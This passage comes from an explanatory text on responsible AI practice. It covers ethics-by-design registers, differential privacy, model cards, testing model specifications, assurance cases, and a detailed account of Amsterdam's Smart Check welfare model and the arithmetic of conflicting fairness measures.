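2. It asks a broad group of stakeholders three questions, each from a different ethical theory. What benefits and harms would follow if many people used the system (utilitarianism)? What would it do to people's character in the long run (virtue ethics)? Which of their own principles do they want to protect (duty ethics)?
3. The team groups the answers into core values, fills gaps from law and philosophy, and has executives and stakeholder representatives rank them.
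4. It writes "ethical value requirements" for each core value, with thresholds where possible.
5. It works out what could stop the system from meeting each requirement, and designs a control against each threat.

The Value Register is a numbered record that links each value to its requirements, threats and controls. The ranking tool's supplier might write the following entry.

| Link in the chain | Entry for the ranking tool |
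|---|---|
| Core value | Equal opportunity |
| Quality of that value | The tool doesn't penalise people for having cared for a relative |
| Ethical value requirement | Adding a five-year career break for care lowers a score by no more than 2 points |
| Threat | The old recruiters rarely invited people with gaps, and the model learned this from them |
| Control | Keep employment dates out of the model and test 500 pairs of applications before each release |

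An auditor can follow the chain in both directions, and someone who later wants to delete the control can see what it was for. This approach resembles the values hierarchy but adds a search for what might go wrong.

Spiekermann and Winkler warn against starting from ready-made lists of principles. They describe students in Vienna who analysed a system for tracking older customers in a fashion shop. One group had read a list that included privacy, and named privacy as the main ethical issue. Another group, which hadn't read the list, talked to customers in the shop and found that they mostly wanted help from staff, and cared less about privacy if they got it. Only the second group talked to customers, so the visit may explain the different findings more than the list does. Privacy may also end up ranked higher than the customers placed it, because the ranking step has to take the law into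 account.

In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) tested the three questions on 71 information systems students. Each student planned features for a bike courier app, a smart teddy bear or a telemedicine system. They first used product roadmapping, an ordinary planning technique based on markets and technology, and then the three questions. The questions produced more than three times as many ideas related to values as roadmapping did, even though each idea was counted only the first time a student had it, which favoured roadmapping because it came first.

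The trial is decent evidence that people find more issues when asked to look. But the ethics task always came second, after six extra hours of teaching, and it included three prompts for exactly the kind of idea the researchers counted. A roadmap isn't meant to produce such ideas. The trial also ended at the idea stage, so it can't show whether the finished products would have been better.

The process can be expensive and has to start early. In a case study with a telemedicine company, the business purpose was already fixed when the analysis began, and managers were mostly unwilling to change it. The technology chief of a UNICEF platform said the method would change 80 to 85% of how one designs a system, and that he would use it again.

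A company can keep a complete register and still release a tool that fails. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) proposes three gates at each stage, from data collection to monitoring: one for measured performance, one for legal and procedural duties, and one for carbon and water use. Software would block the next stage if, say, the ranking tool's miss rate exceeded its threshold. The paper specifies how to evaluate the gates but doesn't yet report any results. Gates make it harder to ignore a bad result when a launch date is close, provided that the person who wants to launch can't change the threshold.

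### Models simple enough to read

The supplier could also choose a model simple enough to write out in full on one page. Suppose the tool gave 20 points for a year of shop work, 15 for being free at weekends and 10 for a food hygiene certificate. An applicant with 30 points would know why, and an auditor could see that career breaks play no part without running a test. Anyone could also see the points for weekends and object that they disadvantage single parents.

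*Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (Rudin, 2019) argues that explanations of complicated models often don't accurately describe what the models compute, and that readable models can often match their accuracy on structured data. For example, *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) found that a simple formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was as accurate as COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts that draws on up to 137 pieces of information about each defendant.

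This works less well for photographs or free text, where the useful patterns don't fit on a page. People can also miss a readable model's errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to predict apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at anticipating its predictions but worse at noticing when it was badly wrong, apparently because they had too much to look at. A readable model can still be unfair, as Amsterdam found with its welfare model.

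### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a person from the fact that her data were used. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and colleagues introduced the idea in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). Let *M* be a procedure that involves some randomness, such as training a model, and let *D* and *D′* be any two datasets that differ by one person's records. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

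*P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)*

In words, adding or removing one person changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e^ε*. A smaller epsilon gives more privacy. (This epsilon has nothing to do with the one in the definition of robustness.)

Suppose an employer thinks there is a 50% chance that one of its staff applied to the supermarket, and then obtains the trained model. The definition limits how sure the employer can become that the person applied.

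| ε | Largest change in probability | Highest the 50% suspicion could rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 3 | 20 times | 95% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% |

These are worst cases, and real attacks usually achieve much less. But a company that advertises "differential privacy" without stating its epsilon tells its customers very little, because at ε = 8 the formal guarantee offers almost no protection.

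To train a model with differential privacy, engineers limit how far any one record can move the model's weights at each step, then add random noise. Abadi, Chu and colleagues (2016) did this in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* with a model that recognizes handwritten digits. It was 97% accurate at ε = 8, 95% at ε = 2 and 90% at ε = 0.5, compared with about 98% without the noise. Their guarantee allows a very small probability, called delta, that the privacy limit set by ε fails.

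The guarantee follows from the training procedure, so an auditor can verify it by checking the code and settings, without thinking of every attack. This kind of check would have avoided the problem with COMPL-AI's privacy benchmark, which gave every model a perfect score.

The noise hurts small groups most because a model needs many examples to learn a pattern despite it. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) reports larger accuracy losses for under-represented groups. Few of the ranking tool's old applications came from minority women, so protecting their privacy could make their scores even less reliable. The supplier would need to check the miss rate for each group at every epsilon it considers. Differential privacy also doesn't stop the model from learning a general pattern, such as that people with gaps get fewer interviews,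 and applying it to someone who never appeared in the training data.

### Filtering, logs and model cards

Leaving information out of the training data is often easier to prove than removing it afterwards, because the supplier can show an auditor the list of fields the model received. In language models, dangerous knowledge has also been much harder to restore when the text containing it was removed before training than when the model unlearned it afterwards.

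But a filter's mistakes can be unfair. Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined a popular training dataset in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). Its makers had dropped every web page containing a word from a blocklist, which disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. The supplier should therefore keep a sample of what its filter discards and have someone read it.

Logging has to be built in early because decisions can't be logged retroactively. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months. The ranking tool's logs could include the data the model received and that day's cut-off, as well as the scores, model versions and recruiters' decisions. Dainow and Brey also suggest that developers should, where possible, be able to return the system to any earlier state to see what it would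 have decided then. A supplier that deletes its logs after six months may comply with the Act, but it can't answer a rejected applicant who complains after eight.

A model card is a short document that describes a model's purpose, performance and limits for potential users. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), and developers now publish many cards on model-sharing sites. In *Model Cards Revisited* (2025), Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej extracted 43 documentation requirements from 26 ethics guidelines, three documentation frameworks and other sources, then looked for each requirement in ten real cards.

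All ten cards included some information about the quality of the training data, the evaluation or the results. None described how the developers would keep the model accurate over time, or how they protected it from outside attacks and safeguarded the privacy of people in the data. Explainability, users' autonomy and fairness also got little attention. Ten cards is a small sample, but the researchers didn't single out poor ones, since five came from a set that earlier studies had praised. The developers may have had safeguards that their cards didn't mention, but the supplier of a hiring tool built on such a model would have to find out some other way, and may not be able to.

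### Behavioural specifications for language models

The supplier of a ranking tool can list the factors that its scores must not depend on. Users can ask a chatbot almost anything, so some developers write a behavioural specification, a document that describes how the model should behave.

OpenAI's Model Spec combines rules that nobody may override with defaults that a business or user can change, and illustrates many of them with examples of good and bad answers. It ranks OpenAI's rules above instructions from a business that builds on the model, and ranks those above the user's. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its first constitution, a list of short principles from 2023, with a much longer document that mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour the company wants and includes only a few absolute prohibitions.

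After writing the guidelines, developers still have to train the model to follow them. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes one way to do this. The model answers a prompt, criticises its answer using a written principle and rewrites it, and the developers train it on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and the developers use these choices as the reward for further training. In OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024), the model first reasons about prompts that include the relevant rules. A second model filters the results, and the developers then train the first model on them with the rules removed, so that it learns to recall the rules.

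Both methods use models to judge whether an answer follows the text. A badly worded rule can therefore affect thousands of training examples before a person notices.

### Testing whether a model follows its specification

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) proposed that, at a minimum, a developer's model should follow the developer's own document, as judged by the developer's own model. They split three documents into 118 statements and used GPT-4.1 to write 20 test prompts for each. A judge then marked whether each answer followed the statement.

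| Developer | Statements | Answers that followed the developer's document |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 82% |
| OpenAI | 46 | 76% |
| Google | 23 | 64% |

Each company followed a different document, so the table doesn't rank the companies. Google's was a set of rules for Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot, and newer models are unlikely to follow those rules closely. The researchers also chose prompts to draw out a mixture of good and bad answers, so the percentages don't estimate how often the models break the rules in ordinary use.

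Reading the failures was more useful. Under one Model Spec statement about preventing imminent harm, the model should offer a disclaimer and only generic advice. Judges failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR, which is what someone whose father has collapsed needs to know. The judges applied the statement as written, so the fault was in its wording. A developer that used those verdicts as a training reward would have taught its model to be less helpful in an emergency.

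In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such faults. They had models write requests in which two values from a list of 3,307 conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling his board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50%, with no caveats. Filtering left more than 410,000 requests.

Twelve models from four companies answered, and another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The measure of disagreement was

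*D = the larger of the two standard deviations of the scores, one for each value*

If six models score 5 and the other six score 2, the standard deviation is 1.5, which was the threshold for high disagreement.

Five of the twelve models came from OpenAI, which had trained them all to follow the Model Spec. Three models from different companies judged by majority vote whether the answers complied. Each column covers 1,000 requests.

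| | Random requests | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among OpenAI's five |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five complied | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| None complied | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The bottom row is interesting because when five models respond to a request in very different ways and a clear document covers it, at least one should usually comply. When none does, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the document is at fault. In examples they read, they found principles that contradicted each other or could be interpreted in several ways. In a further comparison, all five models failed to comply on 0.7% of the requests with the least disagreement and 9.7% of those with the most.

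The five models may also share a fault, since the same company trained them. The result also depends heavily on the judges, who agreed with each other only about 70% of the time. If one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer, the 9.7% becomes 49.4%. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, a competitor, but they chose the Model Spec because it was the only detailed public specification at the time. Looking for disagreement between models seems to be an easy way to find passages that need rewriting, though a person still has to read them.

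Later work has examined the written rules more closely. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (2026) describes debt-collection voice agents whose training and tests were both based on one written procedure. If the procedure misstates the law, the agent learns the mistake and the test counts it as correct, so the error goes unnoticed. The researchers therefore audit the procedure separately. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) addresses how to find contradictions, and cites a set of tests and a dataset that OpenAI has released for its Model Spec. Publishing tests lets outsiders check the questions as well as the scores.

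### Assurance cases

By now the supplier might have a Value Register, a list of model inputs, logs and several test reports. An assurance case organises these into an argument that somebody else can check. It contains a claim about the system in a particular use, evidence, and the reasons the evidence supports the claim. A good one also lists defeaters, which are facts that would make the argument fail. Engineers have long written such cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, usually calling them safety cases.

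*A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2024) adapts assurance arguments to ethics, with a robot taxi service as its example. The top claim is that using the system for its purpose in its setting is ethically acceptable. Three arguments cover its benefits, its harms and its effects on people's autonomy. A fourth, on justice, draws on those three to assess whether the benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected. Transparency supports all four, because nobody can check an argument without access to the facts behind it.

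Here is a sketch for the ranking tool, using the invented results from earlier.

| Argument | Claim | Evidence | A defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Suitable applicants are more likely to reach a recruiter than under random reading | 60% reached one in the trial, compared with 20% | The trial panel shared the old recruiters' prejudices |
| Harm | The tool fails to read fewer than 1% of applications | No failures in 300 tests | All 300 applications were typed |
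| Autonomy | Recruiters can overrule the ranking, and applicants can appeal to a person | Logs and the results of test appeals | Recruiters never open the bottom 8,000 |
| Justice | No group bears an unfair share of the missed chances | Miss rates and impact ratios by group | Minority women have an impact ratio of 0.49 |
| Transparency | An outsider can check the other four | Documentation, logs and test data | The supplier withholds the old applications |

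Two of the defeaters are known to be true. The recruiters stop at 2,000, and the ratio is 0.49. The supplier can't honestly make the top claim until it repairs the tool or gives a good reason why the ratio is acceptable. This would be easier to overlook if the same facts were spread over five reports.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to advanced AI models and describes four kinds of argument a developer could make: the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it can be trusted not to cause one even though it could, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. For example, a developer's argument might rest on a control that can shut a model down within a minute of an order. The minute starts only when somebody gives the order, so the control offers little protection if nobody notices the problem for a day.

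### The objection that assurance cases seek confirmation

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is, as Leveson (2011) argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. In 2006, for example, a British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for over 30 years, and had treated the case as paperwork. They missed the dangers that it should have revealed.

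A company selling a hiring tool has the same temptation and fears the consequences less. Leveson's remedy is to have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe instead. In *Eliminative Argumentation*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2015) propose that the team list reasons to doubt each claim and then try to eliminate them. Confidence grows as the team eliminates doubts, and the team reports in the case how many remain. This is an improvement, but a team can still eliminate every doubt by listing only easy ones.

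It therefore matters who writes the list. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a second group should write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and that a regulator should decide between the two cases, much as a court does. For the ranking tool, a jobseekers' organisation could write the opposing case, with a paid expert and access to the logs. The organisation would have good reason to ask about the 8,000 applications that nobody opens, though the supplier would dislike the arrangement and somebody would have to pay for it.

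## Amsterdam's welfare model: designed, tested, repaired and stopped

Amsterdam tried most of these methods on one system. Between 2019 and 2023 the city designed, tested, repaired and dropped Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for staff to investigate. A council of welfare recipients studied the plan and told the city to stop, which was similar to the case a jobseekers' organisation might write against the ranking tool. Officials shared enough with journalists that outsiders can check much of what happened.

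### What the city wanted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities. The caseworker can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced. Her payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures a city adviser gave reporters for Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

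The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's initial review. It hoped to investigate fewer people, be right about more of them and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the purpose as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much money has to pay it back. The city projected that each year the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save the city €2.4 million.

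Officials had good reason to be careful, because the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 over a scandal in which authorities used an algorithm to look for childcare benefits fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the model as an explainable boosting machine, a readable type of model that adds up a contribution from each feature. Its 15 features included the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations and flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

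According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the model in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether an application the model had flagged needed investigating, a second would investigate it and a third would make the final decision. The city also planned to train staff not to trust the model too much.

### The people who told the city to stop

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. In late 2021, city employees first presented the plan to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. In March 2022, the Participation Council advised them to stop.

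The council objected to more than the model's accuracy, according to a summary on the research platform openresearch.amsterdam. Members thought it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud. They objected to the city using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. They also thought it disproportionate to process so much personal data when, by their figure, only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

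In response to the advice, the city removed age and some other features from the model but carried on with it. More safeguards might not have persuaded the council. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in AI for welfare decisions, and that they still rejected its use.

### One model, opposite biases

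The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. "Wrongly flagged" here means that staff saw no need for further investigation, though the applicant may still have made a mistake.

Here is how the first model treated people with and without Dutch nationality, in figures from Lighthouse Reports.

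| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Group that looks worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

Among applicants who didn't need investigating, the model was much more likely to flag non-Dutch people than Dutch people. But its flags were more likely to be correct for non-Dutch applicants, so on that measure it was biased against Dutch people.

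The size of the bias also depends on the denominator. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch people when measured by false positive share, and 70% more likely when measured by false positive rate.

Leaving out nationality hadn't prevented any of this. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022), published the month the city first ran the model, warns that bias often arises when models use sensitive information such as age or gender. Smart Check used neither, but its features could still correlate with them.

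The city chose the false positive share as its measure of fairness. Officials reasoned that investigating people without good cause harms them, so the burden of such investigations should be equal across groups. They rejected the false discovery rate because it focuses on how efficient the model's predictions are rather than on the model's overall effect on vulnerable groups.

That is a sensible reason, but the measure divides the number of people wrongly flagged by everyone in the group, including those who do need investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, it would have met the city's standard perfectly while still flagging 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who didn't need investigating, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

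### Why the measures conflict

The reason is arithmetic. In a group of *N* people, a share *p*, called the base rate, truly need investigating. *FNR* is the share of those people whom the model misses, and *PPV* is the share of its flags that are correct, or one minus the false discovery rate.

1. The model correctly flags *p × N × (1 − FNR)* people.
2. For every correct flag there are *(1 − PPV) / PPV* wrong ones, so multiplying the first number by this ratio gives the number of people wrongly flagged.
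3. The number of people who don't need investigating is *(1 − p) × N*. Dividing the wrong flags by this number gives the false positive rate:

*FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)*

The base rates for Amsterdam follow from the table. Dividing a group's false positive share by its false positive rate gives the share of the group that doesn't need investigating, and the rest is the base rate. For Dutch applicants the division is 13.70 / 25.86, or 53%, so the base rate is about 47%. For non-Dutch applicants it is 17.68 / 43.88, or 40%, so the base rate is about 60%. The model correctly flagged 20.88% of all Dutch applicants and 35.36% of all non-Dutch ones, so it missed 55.6% of the Dutch applicants it should have flagged and 40.8% of the non-Dutch ones.

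| | *p / (1 − p)* | *(1 − PPV) / PPV* | *1 − FNR* | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.888 | 0.656 | 0.444 | 25.9% |
| Non-Dutch | 1.482 | 0.500 | 0.592 | 43.9% |

The products match the published rates because the formula is true of any set of flags. We can also use it to work out what a fairer model could achieve. Suppose engineers got the false discovery rate to 35% and the miss rate to 50% for both groups. The false positive rates would still be 24% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch ones, purely because the first factor differs between the groups. The ranking tool had the same problem. Its false discovery rates and miss rates were equal for women and men, but its false positive rate was 5% for women and 8.6% for men.

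Chouldechova (2017) used this formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to show that two groups with different base rates can't have the same false discovery rate, false positive rate and miss rate all at once. The only exceptions are when the model's flags are all correct or all wrong.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions: a given score should correspond to the same probability of having the predicted property in each group, people who have the property should get the same average score in each group, and so should people who don't. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

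Lighthouse Reports goes further and claims that, when base rates differ, narrowing the gap in false positive rates will "invariably" widen the gap in false discovery rates, the gap in the share flagged, or both. Neither theorem implies this, and the city's figures would provide a counterexample if the city had cancelled a quarter of the first model's flags on non-Dutch applicants, chosen at random.

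| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch, first model | Non-Dutch, after cancelling a quarter of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | 39.8% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 32.9% |
| Miss rate | 55.6% | 40.8% | 55.6% |

The gap in false discovery rates stays the same, and every other gap shrinks. This would be a poor repair because it throws away correct flags and treats people differently by nationality, which may be illegal. But it shows that a team can often narrow one gap without widening the others, though it can't close them all.

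The base rates of 47% and 60% are also much higher than normal, since caseworkers used to flag only about 7% of people. If 5% of one group and 8% of another needed investigating, equal false positive shares would produce almost equal false positive rates, and the weakness in the city's measure would hardly matter. The conflict with the false discovery rate would remain, because that conflict depends on the ratio of the two groups' values of *p / (1 − p)*, which can be large even when both base rates are small.

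### The repair

The first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city had also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before introducing a model. It found that they were biased against women and Dutch nationals instead.

The team knew the city would cancel the project if the model stayed biased, so it reweighted the training data. The reweighting corrected only for nationality and was meant to weaken the link between a non-Western nationality and the label "investigation-worthy".

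On the earlier applications, this made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal, and internal tests found the model 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that disparity also grew. A city spokesperson later said the city's bias analysis hadn't looked at whether applicants had children.

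Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that the repaired model might be fair to migrants on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in particular postcodes. A team can test some of these combinations, but narrower groups contain fewer people, which makes the results less reliable.

### The live pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the repaired model on real applications. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while the Algorithm Register lists April to July. City councillors learned of the pilot only in March, when officials had originally planned to start it.

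The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people than non-Dutch people. Although the city had built the model to reduce the number of investigations, it increased them. It was also barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

The city's account is more favorable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Sources disagree about whether the model could be compared with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center story describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports describes the model as fully replacing the old process, which left nothing to compare it with. If Lighthouse Reports is right, it's hard to see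 how the city could know that false positives had fallen.

The journalists' account of the model's performance is more convincing because they had the detailed results. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, barred the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent the city their tests. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, officials ran the tests on the real data and returned totals for eight groupings by sex, age, nationality and parenthood. Other governments could copy this arrangement, though the auditor has to trust whoever runs the tests. Better records would have helped both the city and the journalists, because the city couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some of its new figures for the repaired model differed from those in its own bias report.

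### Whether the reversal could be chance

However, "inconclusive" may be the right word for the results on bias. The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, and a 22% gap between women and men could reflect many people or only a few. Suppose 800 applications came from women and 800 from men. The last column of the table below gives the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the model was equally likely to wrongly flag a woman and a man.

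| Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (5%) | 49 (6.1%) | About 1 in 3 |
| 80 (10%) | 98 (12.2%) | About 1 in 6 |
| 160 (20%) | 195 (24.4%) | About 1 in 30 |

The gap would meet the usual 1-in-20 threshold for statistical significance only if the model had wrongly flagged about 18% of men and 22% of women. That is possible, given how many people it flagged, but wrong flags alone would then have been nearly three times as common as all the caseworkers' flags.

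Making more comparisons also raises the chance that a gap passes the 1 in 20 test by luck. With eight independent comparisons and no real bias, the chance that at least one gap passes is about one in three. The true figure is somewhat lower because the city's groupings overlap (everyone under 30 is also under 40).

The reversal by nationality may well be real, since Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share "substantially higher" for Dutch applicants. The size of the gap is better evidence than its direction, because even after a perfect repair, chance would produce some gap in a new sample, and half the time that gap would look like a reversal.

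The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months of testing. Even at the slowest pace the reported dates imply, this would have more than tripled the sample. With that much data, a gap between 10% and 12.2% would arise by chance only about one time in 100. Collecting the data would also have put some welfare applicants through unnecessary investigations so that the city could measure its error rate.

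### What may have gone wrong

The training data are the most obvious suspect. More than half of the past investigations carried the label "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A model trained on such data will be too suspicious of ordinary applicants. To see how much this could matter, suppose the training data were exactly half positive, the true base rate was 7% and nothing else differed. An application at the 0.56 threshold has odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27, in the training data. In practice the odds would be

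*1.27 × (0.07 / 0.93) = 0.096*

which is a probability of about 9%. Staff would be investigating people who had a 91% chance of not needing it. The real figure would differ, because caseworkers had picked the past cases for looking suspicious, but the calculation supports the journalists' view that the threshold was too low. Raising it would have been easy, and the city could have done so before the pilot by testing the model on a random sample of applications.

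A low threshold explains the extra investigations better than it explains the reversed bias. The reweighting may have overcorrected, because the team calculated the weights from past investigations and then applied the model to everybody. This could explain why the bias changed by nationality, but less easily why it changed by sex, since the team hadn't tried to correct for sex.

The labels are another possible cause. The city admitted that what counted as worth investigating was open to interpretation. Staff made that judgement both in the cases used as training data and when they checked the model's flags, so a change in how they judged cases would look like a change in the model. The pilot showed the same bias as the caseworkers, against women and Dutch nationals. That may point to the labels as the cause, but the gaps are so uncertain that it could be a coincidence.

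### Failure or success?

In November 2023 de Zwart formally advised the city to stop. He argued that the model risked automating unequal treatment, and that the city hadn't shown it was useful enough to justify the risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot, and the city council agreed with him in April 2024. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

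Lighthouse Reports sees the project as a failure. Amsterdam did what advocates of responsible AI recommend, but the model was still biased and no more effective than the people it was meant to replace. De Zwart thinks the city used every tool available on something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". The Participation Council had reached much the same conclusion 20 months earlier, before the pilot began.

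The other reading is that the method worked. The city measured its model against a standard it chose in advance, found that the model fell short and stopped using it after it had processed at most 1,600 applications. Rotterdam, by contrast, told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

The first reading seems right about the design, and the second about the assessment. Outside advice, a readable model and a list of harmless-looking features did not produce a fair system, and the repair was not shown to work on new applicants. Testing protected people, but partly because the officials in charge were willing to accept a bad result. An official with more to lose could have judged the model by its false discovery rate, or quoted the 20% improvement and continued.

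The condition for continuing was also badly chosen. According to openresearch.amsterdam, Groot Wassink stopped because the city couldn't rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. No sample is large enough to provide that certainty. The city could have required 95% confidence that one group's false positive share was no more than, say, 1.2 times another's. The team could then have worked out how many applications it needed and when to give up.

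Nobody held the caseworkers to either standard. The city went back to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, described going back as "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Its public Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still presents the claims from before the pilot, including that the model treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

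De Zwart has asked why the city doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Such a model could have the same statistical problems, but a false positive might only mean that someone gets an unnecessary letter. Missing someone who is entitled to welfare would be the more serious error, so the city would need a different measure of fairness.

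## Whether the tools and guidelines have been shown to work

Despite Amsterdam's failure, the methods it used may have been useful, because without them the city might have built something worse and never noticed. To find out whether a tool or guideline helps, researchers have to compare people who used it with similar people who didn't, and they have rarely done that.

### What the available tools cover

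The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps an online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. On 17 July 2025 it listed 938, including bias-measuring software, checklists and training courses. In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) found that transparency was the most common aim, followed by fairness and robustness, while few tools dealt with explainability, digital security or the environment. The ranking tool's supplier would therefore have plenty of software for comparing women's and men's scores, but much less for explaining a score to a rejected applicant. Training was the least common type of tool.

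Twenty-four of the entries are trust marks, labels or certificates that an organisation can earn by meeting certain criteria. They mostly cover testing a finished system and monitoring it in use, and cover planning and data collection less. The supplier's most important choice, to treat recruiters' old invitations as a measure of suitability, came long before testing and monitoring.

Papademas and colleagues counted the tools by the OECD's labels, without checking the labels or testing the tools. They counted a tool towards fairness if the catalogue listed fairness as one of its aims, whether or not the tool had made any system fairer.

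### How researchers evaluate the tools

*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications on 27 tools. It distinguished usability (how easily people can use a tool) from effectiveness (whether using it causes the intended change). Most of the evaluations were about usability. Only four publications discussed effectiveness directly, and only two of those studied it. Both studied workshop guides, one in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops.

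In a typical evaluation, one person tries a tool on a public dataset, such as American census records from 1994, while researchers watch or ask questions. The participants often come from the researchers' own networks, and some are students. Such a study can reveal confusing screens, but not what happens when a developer finds a bias problem two days before a launch and has to tell her manager. Some tools are supposed to make developers stop and reconsider what they are building, and making these tools easy to use can work against that purpose.

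Berman and colleagues chose the 27 tools for variety and finished searching in 2022, so their counts don't describe all tools. A newer and much larger review, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the evidence is still thin. It covers 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published up to August 2025. Of those studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so what we know about responsible AI in companies comes mostly from what their employees say about it.

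### A hiring rule in the wrong place

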